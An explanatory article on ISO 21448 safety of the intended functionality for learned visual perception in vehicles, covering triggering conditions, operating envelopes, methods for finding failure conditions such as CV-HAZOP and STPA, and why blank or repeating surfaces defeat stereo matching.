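# Operating envelopes for learned visual perception: triggering conditions, validation and exit detection under ISO 21448

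## What do SOTIF, triggering condition and operating envelope mean?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is a branch of road-vehicle safety that deals with cars that cause harm even though every part works as its makers built it. The governing document is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022. It applies to functions that need an accurate picture of the surroundings and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. These are emergency interventions, such as automatic braking, and driving automation from Level 1 (the system assists with steering or speed) to Level 5 (it drives everywhere). Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors who are competent in ISO 21448, and that German law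 accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

ISO (2022) illustrates SOTIF with a car on a highway. Its automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part has failed. Suppose a camera supplies the images. The picture is sharp, the computer runs the program correctly and the brakes respond as they should. The car brakes only because the system misclassifies this sign on this stretch of road.

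### From triggering condition to harm

ISO describes such a case as a chain of causes and effects.

| Step | Meaning | In the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour | Whatever makes this sign, seen from this road, pass for a vehicle |
| Functional insufficiency of an element | An incomplete specification or a limit of technical capability, which the triggering condition activates | The classifier's low accuracy on such signs |
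| Output insufficiency | The inadequate result that the element then delivers | A "vehicle" where there is none |
| Hazardous behaviour | ISO gives no definition; Putze and colleagues propose behaviour that can lead to a hazard | The car brakes with a clear road ahead |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm that the vehicle's hazardous behaviour causes | Sudden slowing in moving traffic |
| Harm | Injury or damage to the health of people | The driver behind runs into the car and is hurt |

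In the first row, the triggering condition, as ISO defines it, is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. This is more than the sign itself, since cars regularly pass signs without braking. It might be a low sun together with a bend that makes the sign appear to be in the middle of the lane, and ISO allows for several conditions that build up gradually. Some may be conditions of the car itself, because a scene in ISO's sense can include tyre pressure. Misuse also counts if it directly provokes the behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a shorter definition that is easier to remember but covers only conditions external to the vehicle, so it excludes tyre pressure.

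Functional insufficiencies can occur in the system as a whole or in one of its elements, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) groups under "sense", "plan" and "act". They are either performance insufficiencies, which are limits of technical capability such as a sensor's range or a network's accuracy, or insufficiencies of specification. Putze and colleagues show both in one scene, where a car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe only part of the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency. The developers also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, which is an insufficiency of specification. In the first case, the hazardous behaviour is that the car keeps its distance unchanged, so failing to act can also be hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) offers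 a simple way to list such behaviours by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what the car should do, which gives results such as missing, insufficient and unintended hard braking.

The missing definition in the fourth row matters because hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all rest on "hazardous behaviour". In its diagrams, ISO in turn explains hazardous behaviour through triggering conditions and insufficiencies. Putze and colleagues conclude that the definitions are circular and leave SOTIF itself without a clear meaning. They propose a small repair, which is to define a hazard as any potential source of harm, as an older and more general ISO guide does, and to define the other terms from that. Some repair of this kind is hard to avoid, because an engineer has to be able to count hazardous behaviour to show that it occurs less than once in a given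 number of hours.

A hazard does not always cause harm. On an empty road, the false braking only delays the car by a few seconds. With another car close behind, it becomes what ISO calls a hazardous event, and people are harmed if nobody controls it. The risk therefore depends on how often the car meets the triggering condition and how often it drives where sudden braking can hurt someone. Multiplying these two frequencies may well give the wrong result. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that the two are generally not independent and that ISO requires developers to account for the dependence. For example, if the signs that trigger false braking are mostly at busy interchanges, the car will brake falsely mostly where doing so is most dangerous.

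ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition until someone has established that it can start such a reaction. For example, an engineer might suspect that the car could mistake square signs at the crest of a hill for vans. If the car brakes for such a sign in a track test, the triggering condition is no longer just potential. Insufficiencies are also called potential until they are established. Developers collect candidates through systematic analysis and from field experience, and a working list includes both proven and suspected ones.

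The effect of a single weakness depends on the rest of the system. If the car brakes on the camera result alone, the classifier has a single-point functional insufficiency, because its error leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the braking function also needs a radar to confirm the obstacle, the camera's error leads to hazardous behaviour only when the radar also errs, perhaps on the strong echo of a metal sign. The classifier's weakness is then a multiple-point insufficiency. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the two sensors fail under different conditions, and a large metal sign may cause errors in both.

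### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous ones, area 3 unknown hazardous ones and area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. The road-sign scenario begins in area 3 because nobody has thought of it. It moves to area 2 when unexplained braking on a test drive reveals it. If the developers then change the function so that the car no longer brakes there, the scenario moves to area 1.

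Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard set out this work in order. Developers specify the function (5), identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (6), and look for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7). They modify the function where the risk is too high (8), plan how to verify and validate it (9), and evaluate it in known scenarios (10) and then in unknown ones (11). They then judge whether the overall result is good enough for release (12) and monitor the vehicles on the road afterwards (13). An acceptance criterion might be one accident per given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that supports the claim that the criterion is met, such as a set number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour.

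Area 3 is the difficult one. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one common scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found 16 methods in the standard for evaluating residual risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the more basic objection that ISO 21448 presumes developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, somewhat weakens that objection. As Reichenbächer and colleagues describe it, developers may have to reopen the risk evaluation when a new triggering condition turns up after the car is on the road.

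### How three standards divide the work

Faults, such as a memory fault that garbles the camera image, fall under an older series, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), rather than ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers what happens when the electronics deviate from the intended function, which is assumed to be safe. ISO 21448 is not based on that assumption. The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to elements that contain AI models. Its topics include data sets, safety requirements for a trained model and ways to test it, while the other two cover the vehicle's hazard analysis.

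Not every function needs all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a learned estimator of a battery's state of charge, which needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because it involves no complex sensor. The road-sign classifier falls under all three if it is a trained model, and a low rating for faults would not exempt it from SOTIF analysis. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed the unintended activation of a hands-off steering function. It received the ISO 26262 rating for non-critical components because the driver remains responsible, but their SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

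*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares these and several other standards. It rates ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the weaknesses of deep networks, but concludes that even together the standards do not fully cover those weaknesses.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is in force but under revision. ISO's catalogue has listed it as "to be revised" since 14 October 2025, and the committee opened the working-draft stage for a successor with the same title on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 registered projects for two full standards under the same number, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety —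 Part 2* on general requirements. Clause numbers and definitions may therefore change within a few years.

### Why the limits of a learned module are hard to state

A perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as labelled boxes around cars and pedestrians or a distance for each point in a camera image. In a learned module, a neural network does this. Convolutional networks, the common type for images, pass the picture through layers of filters, which are small grids of numbers that respond to local patterns. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish low-level perception, which finds edges, textures and basic shapes, from high-level perception, which assembles them into objects and scenes.

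An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in the filters. Engineers run the network on an image for which they know the right answer, and the algorithm measures the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this over a large collection of images until the errors are small. The resulting numbers, and therefore the training images, determine how the network behaves from then on.

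Suppose a programmer had written a rule that any object wider than 1.5 metres, with its lower edge less than a metre above the road, is a vehicle. A reviewer could tell from the rule alone that it would mistake wide, low signs, like those at roadworks, for vehicles. A learned classifier contains no such rule. Its border between sign and vehicle depends on the combined effect of many numbers, often millions, whose values depend on the training images.

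Testing can locate parts of that border but not all of it. A colour image of one million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number with more than seven million digits. Almost all of those are noise that no camera will ever record, but the images that roads do produce still far outnumber any test set, and nobody has a formula that separates them from the rest. The words people use to describe conditions, such as "rain", "dusk" and "roadworks", also may not match the differences to which a network responds, so two signs that an engineer would put in one class may fall on opposite sides of the border.

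ISO's examples of insufficient specification include a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the developers left it out of the specification. In a learned module, the training images serve as much of the specification, so a type of sign missing from them is a similar gap, though it may not be recorded in any document. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists what ISO 26262 requires at component level, including written safety requirements and the verification of individual software units. These conventional practices are of limited help with a neural network, because a single filter deep inside it has no written requirement to check it against. ISO evidently recognises this difficulty, since one annex of ISO/PAS 8800 is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning and another discusses what might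 count as a software unit in a neural network.

### The vehicle's domain and the module's envelope

The established way to state a vehicle's limits is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which developers specify the whole driving automation system to function. These conditions can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of hands-off driving on divided highways with clear lane markings at moderate speeds. The ODD is unlimited only at Level 5.

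ISO 21448's list of terms has no counterpart for a single module. "Operating envelope" can be used to mean the set of stated conditions under which one perception module is claimed to meet its performance target. An envelope is validated when evidence supports that claim. The target is a measurable limit, such as a maximum share of wrong detections, which developers derive from the acceptance criterion for the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already derived the AI component's targets from the vehicle's risk criterion, which is not a given for Level 3 systems, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over.

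Suppose a car with the hands-off function just described measures distance with a stereo camera module, which finds the same point in the left and right images and computes its distance from the shift between them. The car reaches a stretch where a smooth, evenly painted wall runs beside the lane. The road is still a divided highway, the markings are clear and the speed is moderate, so every condition of the ODD holds. But each patch of the wall looks like its neighbour, so the module has little to match and its distances there may be badly wrong. This stretch is therefore inside the ODD but outside the module's operating envelope. Conversely, the module may work very well on a city street full of detailed façades, which the ODD excludes.

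It seems more sensible to state the module's limits separately than to write an ODD that excludes the wall, although ISO does count sensing capabilities among the conditions an ODD can contain. Drivers and map makers have to work with the ODD, and neither can readily check the texture of walls. Excluding every road with a blank surface beside it would also leave little highway within the ODD. Once the module's limits are stated, one can ask, as with the camera and the radar, whether another element compensates when conditions exceed them.

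When a car leaves its ODD, the driver or the automation must either carry on the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which ISO calls fallback. A minimal risk condition is a state that reduces risk when the trip cannot be completed, such as standing still on the shoulder. The driver is responsible for fallback at Levels 1 and 2, a user who must be ready to take over is responsible at Level 3, and the system is responsible from Level 4 upwards. Fallback can also follow the detection of a functional insufficiency, which would include an exit from a module's envelope, so it depends on correct detection. In the hands-off function of Abbaspour and colleagues, the perception software checks the lane markings and road geometry to decide whether the car is inside its ODD. If it wrongly finds the conditions met, the function switches on and drivers let go of the wheel on a road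 where they still need to steer. Their remedy is to make the check err towards refusing activation and to confirm its result with other sensors.

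## How are the triggering conditions of a perception function found?

Before developers can state where a perception module works, they have to find out what makes it fail. ISO 21448 places this search in clause 7. The search can start from a description of how vision works, from the structure of the vehicle's own system, or from a large number of recorded or simulated scenes. The methods differ in one important respect, which is whether they can find a condition nobody had thought of. Several only test conditions already on a list.

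### Guideword analysis

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A group of experts divides a plant into parts, lists the quantities that describe each part, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines every quantity with a fixed set of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "No flow" could result from a blocked valve, and "reverse flow" from a failed pump. Going through every combination makes the group consider deviations they might not think of in an open discussion.

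In 2015, *CV-HAZOP* by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the HAZOP method to computer vision. It replaced the industrial plant with a model of how information travels from a scene to an algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, strikes objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. Information can be lost at every stage. The model divides this chain into seven locations: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Together they have 52 parameters. The medium's, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

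The team used 17 guidewords. Seven are standard in any HAZOP, and the other ten describe deviations in space or time, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster". Pairing each of 52 parameters with each guideword gives 884 combinations. For each one, several experts separately wrote down what it might mean in a real scene, what would follow from it and how it could harm the result. They then compared and merged their findings. This took a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than combinations because some combinations have several meanings, although others have none. For example, "close" does not apply to a camera's electronics.

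The entries are called "visual hazards", but in ISO 21448 terms they are closer to potential triggering conditions, because they describe what degrades the output, not how the vehicle behaves. In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) similarly distinguishes his hazards, which mostly reduce the quality of sensor data, from classical hazards, which injure people. By then, the published checklist had grown to 1,470 entries.

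The main advantage of guideword analysis is that it can find new conditions. It also needs no working system, so developers can do it early. However, the result depends on what the experts can imagine for each cell of the grid. Because the grid varies one parameter at a time, the method tends to miss conditions that do harm only in combination. It also doesn't show how often the conditions occur. For a learned module, the grid's seven locations don't include the set of training images, so nothing prompts the analyst to ask which kinds of wall the network has never seen.

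### Missing and repeating texture in the stereo list

A generic entry such as "object has no texture" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and different analysts read the same entry differently. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision. They began with about 750 generic entries, having left out most of those that concern time, and quickly discarded more than half as irrelevant to stereo. Discussion of the remaining 350 removed duplicates and extreme cases and left 117. Each states as precisely as possible what a test image has to contain. These are the main entries on blank and repeating surfaces:

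| Location and parameter | Guideword | What the test image contains |
|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | Large areas with no texture at all |
| Object, texture | Less | Two objects at the same image height with so little texture that a mismatch is possible |
| Object, complexity | Less | A simple curved object without texture or shading, such as a grey sphere |
| Object, texture | Spatial periodic | A highly repetitive texture along an image row, seen almost head-on |
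| Object, texture | As well as | A texture that repeats on a coarse scale but has small local differences |
| Object, texture | Spatial aperiodic | A large, loosely regular tiling, such as floor tiles with some variation |
| Object, complexity | Other than | Repeating parts of an otherwise complex object, such as a façade with a regular grid of windows |
| Objects, number | Spatial periodic | Identical objects at regular intervals along an image row |

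The mentions of rows, image height and "almost head-on" record details that "repetitive surface" alone would leave out. After calibration, a point in the left image lies on the same row in the right image, so the stereo matching algorithm searches only along that row. A fence of identical vertical bars produces many equally good matches. Long horizontal rails cause a different problem, because the image changes little along the row. The viewing angle matters because perspective makes the distant bars narrower when the fence is at a steep angle to the camera, so they no longer look identical.

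Lighting can also make a scene look blank or repetitive, and a list of difficult wall materials would omit these conditions. Another entry describes the sun directly behind the camera, where a plain object shows no visible shading and its shape disappears. Others cover regularly spaced shadows and rows of lamps, which can each add a repeating pattern to a scene whose surfaces have none.

### Do the listed conditions really cause errors?

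*CV-HAZOP* included a test of this, which is now mainly of historical interest. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo and looked for examples in three public collections of image pairs: two indoor sets from the Middlebury benchmark (26 and 23 pairs) and KITTI (194 pairs of road scenes). They outlined the areas that showed a hazard and ran six well-known algorithms on all the images. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity (the shift between left and right image) was off by more than two pixels, or if the algorithm gave no value. The table gives the share of wrong pixels in the hazard areas divided by the share in the whole image.

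| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census block matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global block matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and their average is about 1.6. As a control, Zendel and colleagues placed boxes of the same size at random positions. The errors there were similar to those in the whole image, so the small size of the hazard areas does not explain the result. The KITTI ratios are the least reliable. KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with many of the same surfaces as the cameras, such as reflective, transparent or very dark ones. The scanner provided a reference value for 46% of all pixels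 but only 37% of those in the hazard areas. The hardest pixels were probably among those without a reference, in which case the KITTI ratios are too low.

The experiment supports the view that experts with a checklist can identify areas that are difficult for an algorithm. It does not show how much missing texture alone harms performance, because the ratios combine its effect with those of glare, darkness and objects that hide one another. None of the six algorithms was a neural network.

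The 2017 study added a learned matcher, MC-CNN, to its set of algorithms and examined five groups of stereo data. Images with a listed hazard were again concentrated among the harder ones for every algorithm and group. Perhaps more usefully, the study found gaps in the data, with usable examples of 48 of the checklist's 117 entries and no examples of 50. Zendel and colleagues excluded the remaining 19 because experts disagreed about them, the affected area was too small or a reference distance was missing. A module could therefore have scored very well on all of this data without being tested on 50 conditions that experts had already listed. Zendel later used the checklist to build WildDash, a collection of road scenes labelled with the hazards in each image, so that testers can compute the performance loss for each hazard separately.

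### Four guidewords applied to surface texture

Suppose a car measures the distance to obstacles with a stereo module and brakes based only on its output. An analyst takes the parameter "surface texture", whose intended state is a surface with enough distinct detail to match, and traces how each deviation from that state affects the car's behaviour.

| Guideword | Deviation on the road | What the module may output | Possible hazardous behaviour |
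|---|---|---|---|
| No | A trailer with a plain white side stands across the lane | No distance for the middle of the trailer, or a value copied from the road beyond it | The car does not brake |
| Less | A concrete barrier with faint stains closes the lane on an overcast day | Distances that jump from one image to the next | The car brakes late, or brakes and then releases |
| Spatial periodic | A gate of identical vertical bars closes the lane | A distance based on the wrong bar, either too large or too small | The car brakes late, or brakes hard far from the gate with another car close behind |
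| Other than | The flat, polished rear door of a lorry mirrors the car that follows it | The distance to the mirror image, which is 40 metres when the door is 20 metres away | The car speeds up to close a gap that does not exist |

The rows call for different responses from developers. If the module reports that it has no distance for the trailer, the braking function can at least respond to the missing value. The gate is harder to handle because a match with the wrong bar can look as good as a match with the right one. The lorry door has plenty of texture, but all of it belongs to something else, so a check for blank areas would not catch the problem.

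Each row is still only a potential triggering condition. A track test of the third row might well show that the result depends on the spacing of the bars. The description would then have to include that spacing.

### Tracing causes through the system

The methods in this group need a description of the particular system, and most of them work through it from end to end. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) apply a simple version to a robot vehicle with emergency braking. The robot detects obstacles with four lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses. Its operational design domain is a straight, dry, one-way road in clear weather with a fixed obstacle at the end. The researchers split the function into sensing, perception algorithm, decision and actuation, and add one condition at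 a time from a database. For each condition, developers and domain experts discuss which of the four parts it affects and whether it could lead to a hazard.

Heavy snow can shorten the range of the lidar until the robot detects the obstacle too late. Fog particles can pass for objects and set off the brakes without cause. Heavy rain, which they put at more than 7.6 millimetres an hour, gets onto the list for a different reason, since it makes the road slippery. The robot decides when to brake by calculating a minimum distance:

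d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration the robot might have during that time, and b its braking deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is 40 metres. If the wet road allowed a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the robot would need 57 metres. It would start braking 17 metres too late in this worst case, even though its perception was correct.

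Decomposition shows where a condition acts, so developers know what to repair. The conditions come from the database, which Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard for describing operating domains. The method therefore mostly tests listed conditions, although the discussions may suggest others. Adding one condition at a time makes causes easy to identify but misses combinations such as fog on a slippery road.

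That database is a hierarchy, in which environmental conditions branch into weather, weather into snow, and snow into light, medium and heavy. An ontology also records how things are related. It might include the facts that tunnels have walls, that some walls are smooth and evenly painted, and that stereo matching needs local contrast. Software can combine these facts and return "tunnel with painted walls" as a candidate, even if no expert has written that down. This can produce new conditions, but only from concepts already in the ontology's vocabulary, so the polished lorry door will not appear if nobody has entered "mirror image".

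System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the accidents that developers want to avoid. Analysts draw the system as a control loop, in which the braking function sends commands to the brakes and receives distances from the stereo module. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or hold it too long. They then look for what could cause each unsafe case. For example, a gate with identical bars could cause the stereo module to report too large a distance, which could delay the brake command.

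STPA is particularly good at finding problems between elements. Suppose the module correctly reports "no distance" for a blank wall, and the braking function treats a missing distance as a free road. Each part meets its specification, but the car still drives into the wall. An analysis of the camera alone would probably miss this. STPA does not supply optical knowledge, however, so unless someone on the team understands stereo matching, the analysis may stop at "distance too large" without tracing the error to the bars. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, add that STPA can generate a very large number of scenarios, but only a small portion are rare ones at the edge of the operating domain.

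### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network adds probabilities to such chains of causes. It consists of a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Here is a small one for the stereo module, with invented numbers:

```
Sun behind the camera ──┐
                        ├──> Low contrast ──> Wrong distance
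Plain surface ──────────┘
```

| Situation | Chance of low contrast |
|---|---|
| Plain surface, sun behind the camera | 90% |
| Plain surface, sun elsewhere | 50% |
| Textured surface | 5% |

Suppose that 20% of scenes contain a plain surface and that the sun is behind the camera in 10%, independently of the surface. The distance is wrong in 30% of cases with low contrast and in 1% of the others. A plain surface with the sun behind the camera has a 90% chance of low contrast, so the chance of a wrong distance is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 27%. It is 15.5% for a plain surface with the sun elsewhere and about 2.5% for a textured one. The average, weighted by how often each situation occurs, is 5.3%.

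The network can also be used to infer the likely cause of an error. Plain surfaces make up a fifth of the scenes but account for 63% of the wrong distances. Figures like these help developers decide which condition to deal with first, which a guideword list cannot do.

So far the network contains only the causes that someone included, but comparing its predictions with recorded data can help engineers find others. For example, in 100 independent scenes with a plain surface and the sun behind the camera, the network might predict about 27 wrong distances while the module produces 40. The gap is nearly three standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Engineers then look at those scenes for something the network leaves out, perhaps a dirty windscreen that scatters the sunlight, and add it as a new cause. Adee and colleagues combine networks and hypothesis tests in this way to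 search for conditions that limit perception.

The statistics only single out certain scenes, and a person still has to recognise what those scenes have in common. The approach also needs recordings with known true distances. A condition that occurs in two scenes out of a hundred thousand will rarely produce a noticeable gap.

### Tables of camera degradation

Some methods aim to cover an existing list thoroughly rather than extend it. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) proposes one for degraded camera images. The method starts from an existing list of thirty noise factors, which are influences that degrade a camera's output. They arise from manufacture (such as a misaligned lens), ageing, use, the environment or interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Experts keep the factors that change the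 brightness or position of pixels and give each a few discrete states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable for the network or bad enough to impair detection.

The next step, which Shahbeigi and colleagues call situation coverage, is to list every feasible combination of states within each of the five types of factor. This gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations for the five types. Each situation can then become a safety requirement, for instance that the module must detect pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away in those conditions.

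A full grid makes omissions visible and covers combinations that one-at-a-time methods leave out. But the grids only combine factors of the same type. A scratched lens comes under "use" and low light under "environment", so the grids never combine them, although a scratch may do most harm at night when headlights shine across it. Combining all five types would give more than 80 million situations, too many to test one by one. The table also describes the camera but not the surfaces in front of it, so it omits the blank wall. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out corner cases such as ghost images from reflections. Their paper is a proposal with illustrative expert judgements, so it does not yet show how well the requirements work in practice.

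### Generated scenarios, altered images and reports from the road

Computers can also generate test scenes. The simplest way is to draw each parameter at random, but with many parameters almost every draw produces an ordinary scene. Hodge and colleagues instead use a language model that runs on a laptop. Given the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, the model writes a scenario as structured text. A second language model points out flaws in the draft, such as a lack of realism, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario and measures how the autonomous system performs. Depending on the scores, the program either varies a scenario in which the system performed poorly or tries something very different. Finally, it groups the results by their scores and descriptions to identify the conditions that the failures share.

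This can find new conditions, and Hodge and colleagues report that it produced more edge cases in simulation than baseline methods did. However, the scenarios mainly arrange obstacles and destinations for a moving robot, so they test its navigation more than its perception. A search for difficult surfaces would depend heavily on the simulator's graphics. If the simulator draws every wall with the same crisp brick pattern, no arrangement of walls will reveal a weakness on smooth plaster. The search could also report failures that no car will encounter, because a simulated wall can be perfectly uniform in a way that real plaster never is.

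Fault injection deliberately introduces a disturbance and observes the response. To test whether blank walls cause distance errors, an engineer could paint the wall a uniform grey in both images of a recorded stereo pair and compare the estimated distances before and after. This isolates the effect of texture well because the rest of the scene stays the same, although a neural network might react to the edge of the painted patch instead of the missing texture. Such a test only covers a condition that is already listed. Random alterations may reveal unexpected conditions, but most of them produce images that a camera would not record.

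Reports of incidents on the road, such as unexplained braking, driver interventions, or a camera and a radar disagreeing about an obstacle, have the advantage of describing conditions that really occurred. Engineers reconstruct the scene, form a hypothesis about the cause and try to reproduce it. This method probably offers the best chance of finding a condition that no expert would have imagined. However, it is slow and misses errors that have no consequences. If the module misjudges a wall beside the lane and the car has no reason to brake, nobody files a report, though the same error could matter a great deal when the wall is straight ahead.

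Recorded video contains many such silent cases, but people cannot watch all of it. For the second version of WildDash, Zendel trained image classifiers to pick out frames with likely hazards. These classifiers save much manual work, but they learn from examples of hazards already on the list, so they cannot be relied on to find new kinds.

### Why no list is ever complete

An analyst can consider all 884 cells of the CV-HAZOP grid, but people chose the grid and the meanings in its cells. A different team might add a 53rd parameter or think of another meaning for an existing cell. The published checklist's growth from 947 to 1,470 entries is consistent with this, though some additions may be more specific versions of older entries. Zendel writes that test data can never completely match the open world, and that no mathematical description of a definitive data set exists.

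Combinations make the analysis harder, since the 117 stereo entries form 6,786 pairs and 260,130 groups of three. Many are impossible or harmless, but analysts would have to check each one. Even a perfect list of describable conditions could miss some failures of a learned module, because the network may respond to differences that have no name. Roads also change after the analysis is finished, as new vehicles, signs and building materials appear.

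Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next failure is to have a cause they have not yet seen. It divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of failures, because many one-off causes suggest that many more have yet to appear. If 30 causes appear exactly once among 200 independent failures, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%. If only two causes appeared once, it would be 1%. The estimate holds only for the kind of driving that produced the sample, and even a result of zero would not prove the list of causes complete.

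ISO 21448 allows release without a complete list of triggering conditions. For unknown hazardous scenarios, clause 11 calls for an evaluation of the whole function, using methods that work without identifying the triggering conditions beforehand. Hodge and colleagues mention simulation and randomised scenarios, and long test drives serve the same purpose. If hazardous behaviour is rare enough in such tests to meet the validation target, developers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable even though some of its causes are unknown. It is difficult to determine how much driving this takes. The argument is also weakened by the lack of any method in the standard for counting the hazardous scenarios that remain. The search for triggering conditions therefore continues after release under clause 13, and engineers add any new ones they identify in road use to the list.

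## Why are blank and repeating surfaces hard for visual matching?

Many entries on the stereo checklist concern surfaces with too little detail or repeating detail, both of which disrupt matching. Matching on a blank wall gives an imprecise distance, while matching on a fence of identical bars can give a precise but incorrect distance.

### From matched patches to distances

A matching algorithm takes a small block of pixels, called a patch, from one image and looks for the most similar patch in another. For each shift it tries, it subtracts the brightness values pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. This sum is called the matching cost, and the algorithm chooses the shift that makes it smallest.

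The example below uses invented brightness values, a patch four pixels wide and noise of one or two grey levels. The true shift is 3 pixels in every row.

| Surface (brightness of the patch) | 0 px | 1 px | 2 px | 3 px | 4 px | 5 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (20, 60, 90, 40) | 2,124 | 7,665 | 5,489 | **9** | 6,190 | 5,274 |
| Blank (100, 102, 99, 100) | 15 | 14 | **2** | 12 | 11 | 21 |
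| Repeating (20, 80, 20, 80) | 13,926 | 6 | 14,166 | 6 | 14,642 | **2** |

On the detailed surface, the correct shift matches far better than any other. On the blank surface, every shift matches about equally well, so the best match depends on noise, and in this case is at 2 pixels. The repeating surface has three excellent matches separated by very poor ones, and which of the three is best again depends on noise.

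In a stereo pair, the winning shift is the disparity d. The distance Z follows from the focal length f, in pixels, and the baseline B, which is the distance between the two cameras:

Z = fB / d

A camera pair with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a baseline B of 0.35 metres gives an object 35 metres away a disparity of 350/35, or 10 pixels. In *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, Huang (2026) names as a main advantage of stereo that calculating distance from disparity does not require recognising the object, so it also works for fallen cargo that no training set contains. However, the calculation depends entirely on finding the right match between the two images.

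A small disparity error Δd causes a distance error of about

ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd / (fB)

For this camera pair, a one-pixel error amounts to 3.5 metres at a distance of 35 metres and 14 metres at 70. The error also grows with roughly the square of the distance in the Kinect, an indoor depth camera. *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015) gives the effect of a one-pixel error in a Kinect as 8.2 millimetres at two feet and 51.1 millimetres at five, a ratio of 6.2, which is close to the square of 5/2. Disparities also become tiny at long range. In Huang's example of a truck with a 30-centimetre baseline and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a vehicle 200 metres ahead has a disparity of only 3 pixels.

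Matching can also be used to measure motion. If a single camera moves sideways by a distance T between two images, a point at distance Z shifts by fT/Z pixels, so the movement takes the place of the baseline. Visual odometry uses the shifts of many points to work out how the camera has moved, and adds up the movements to track its position. Distance is hard to measure when driving forwards, because points near the direction of travel hardly shift. Matthies, Kanade and Szeliski (1989) calculated in *Kalman Filter-based Algorithms for Estimating Depth from Image Sequences* that 9 degrees away from that direction, forward motion leaves 6.3 times as much uncertainty as an equally long sideways motion.

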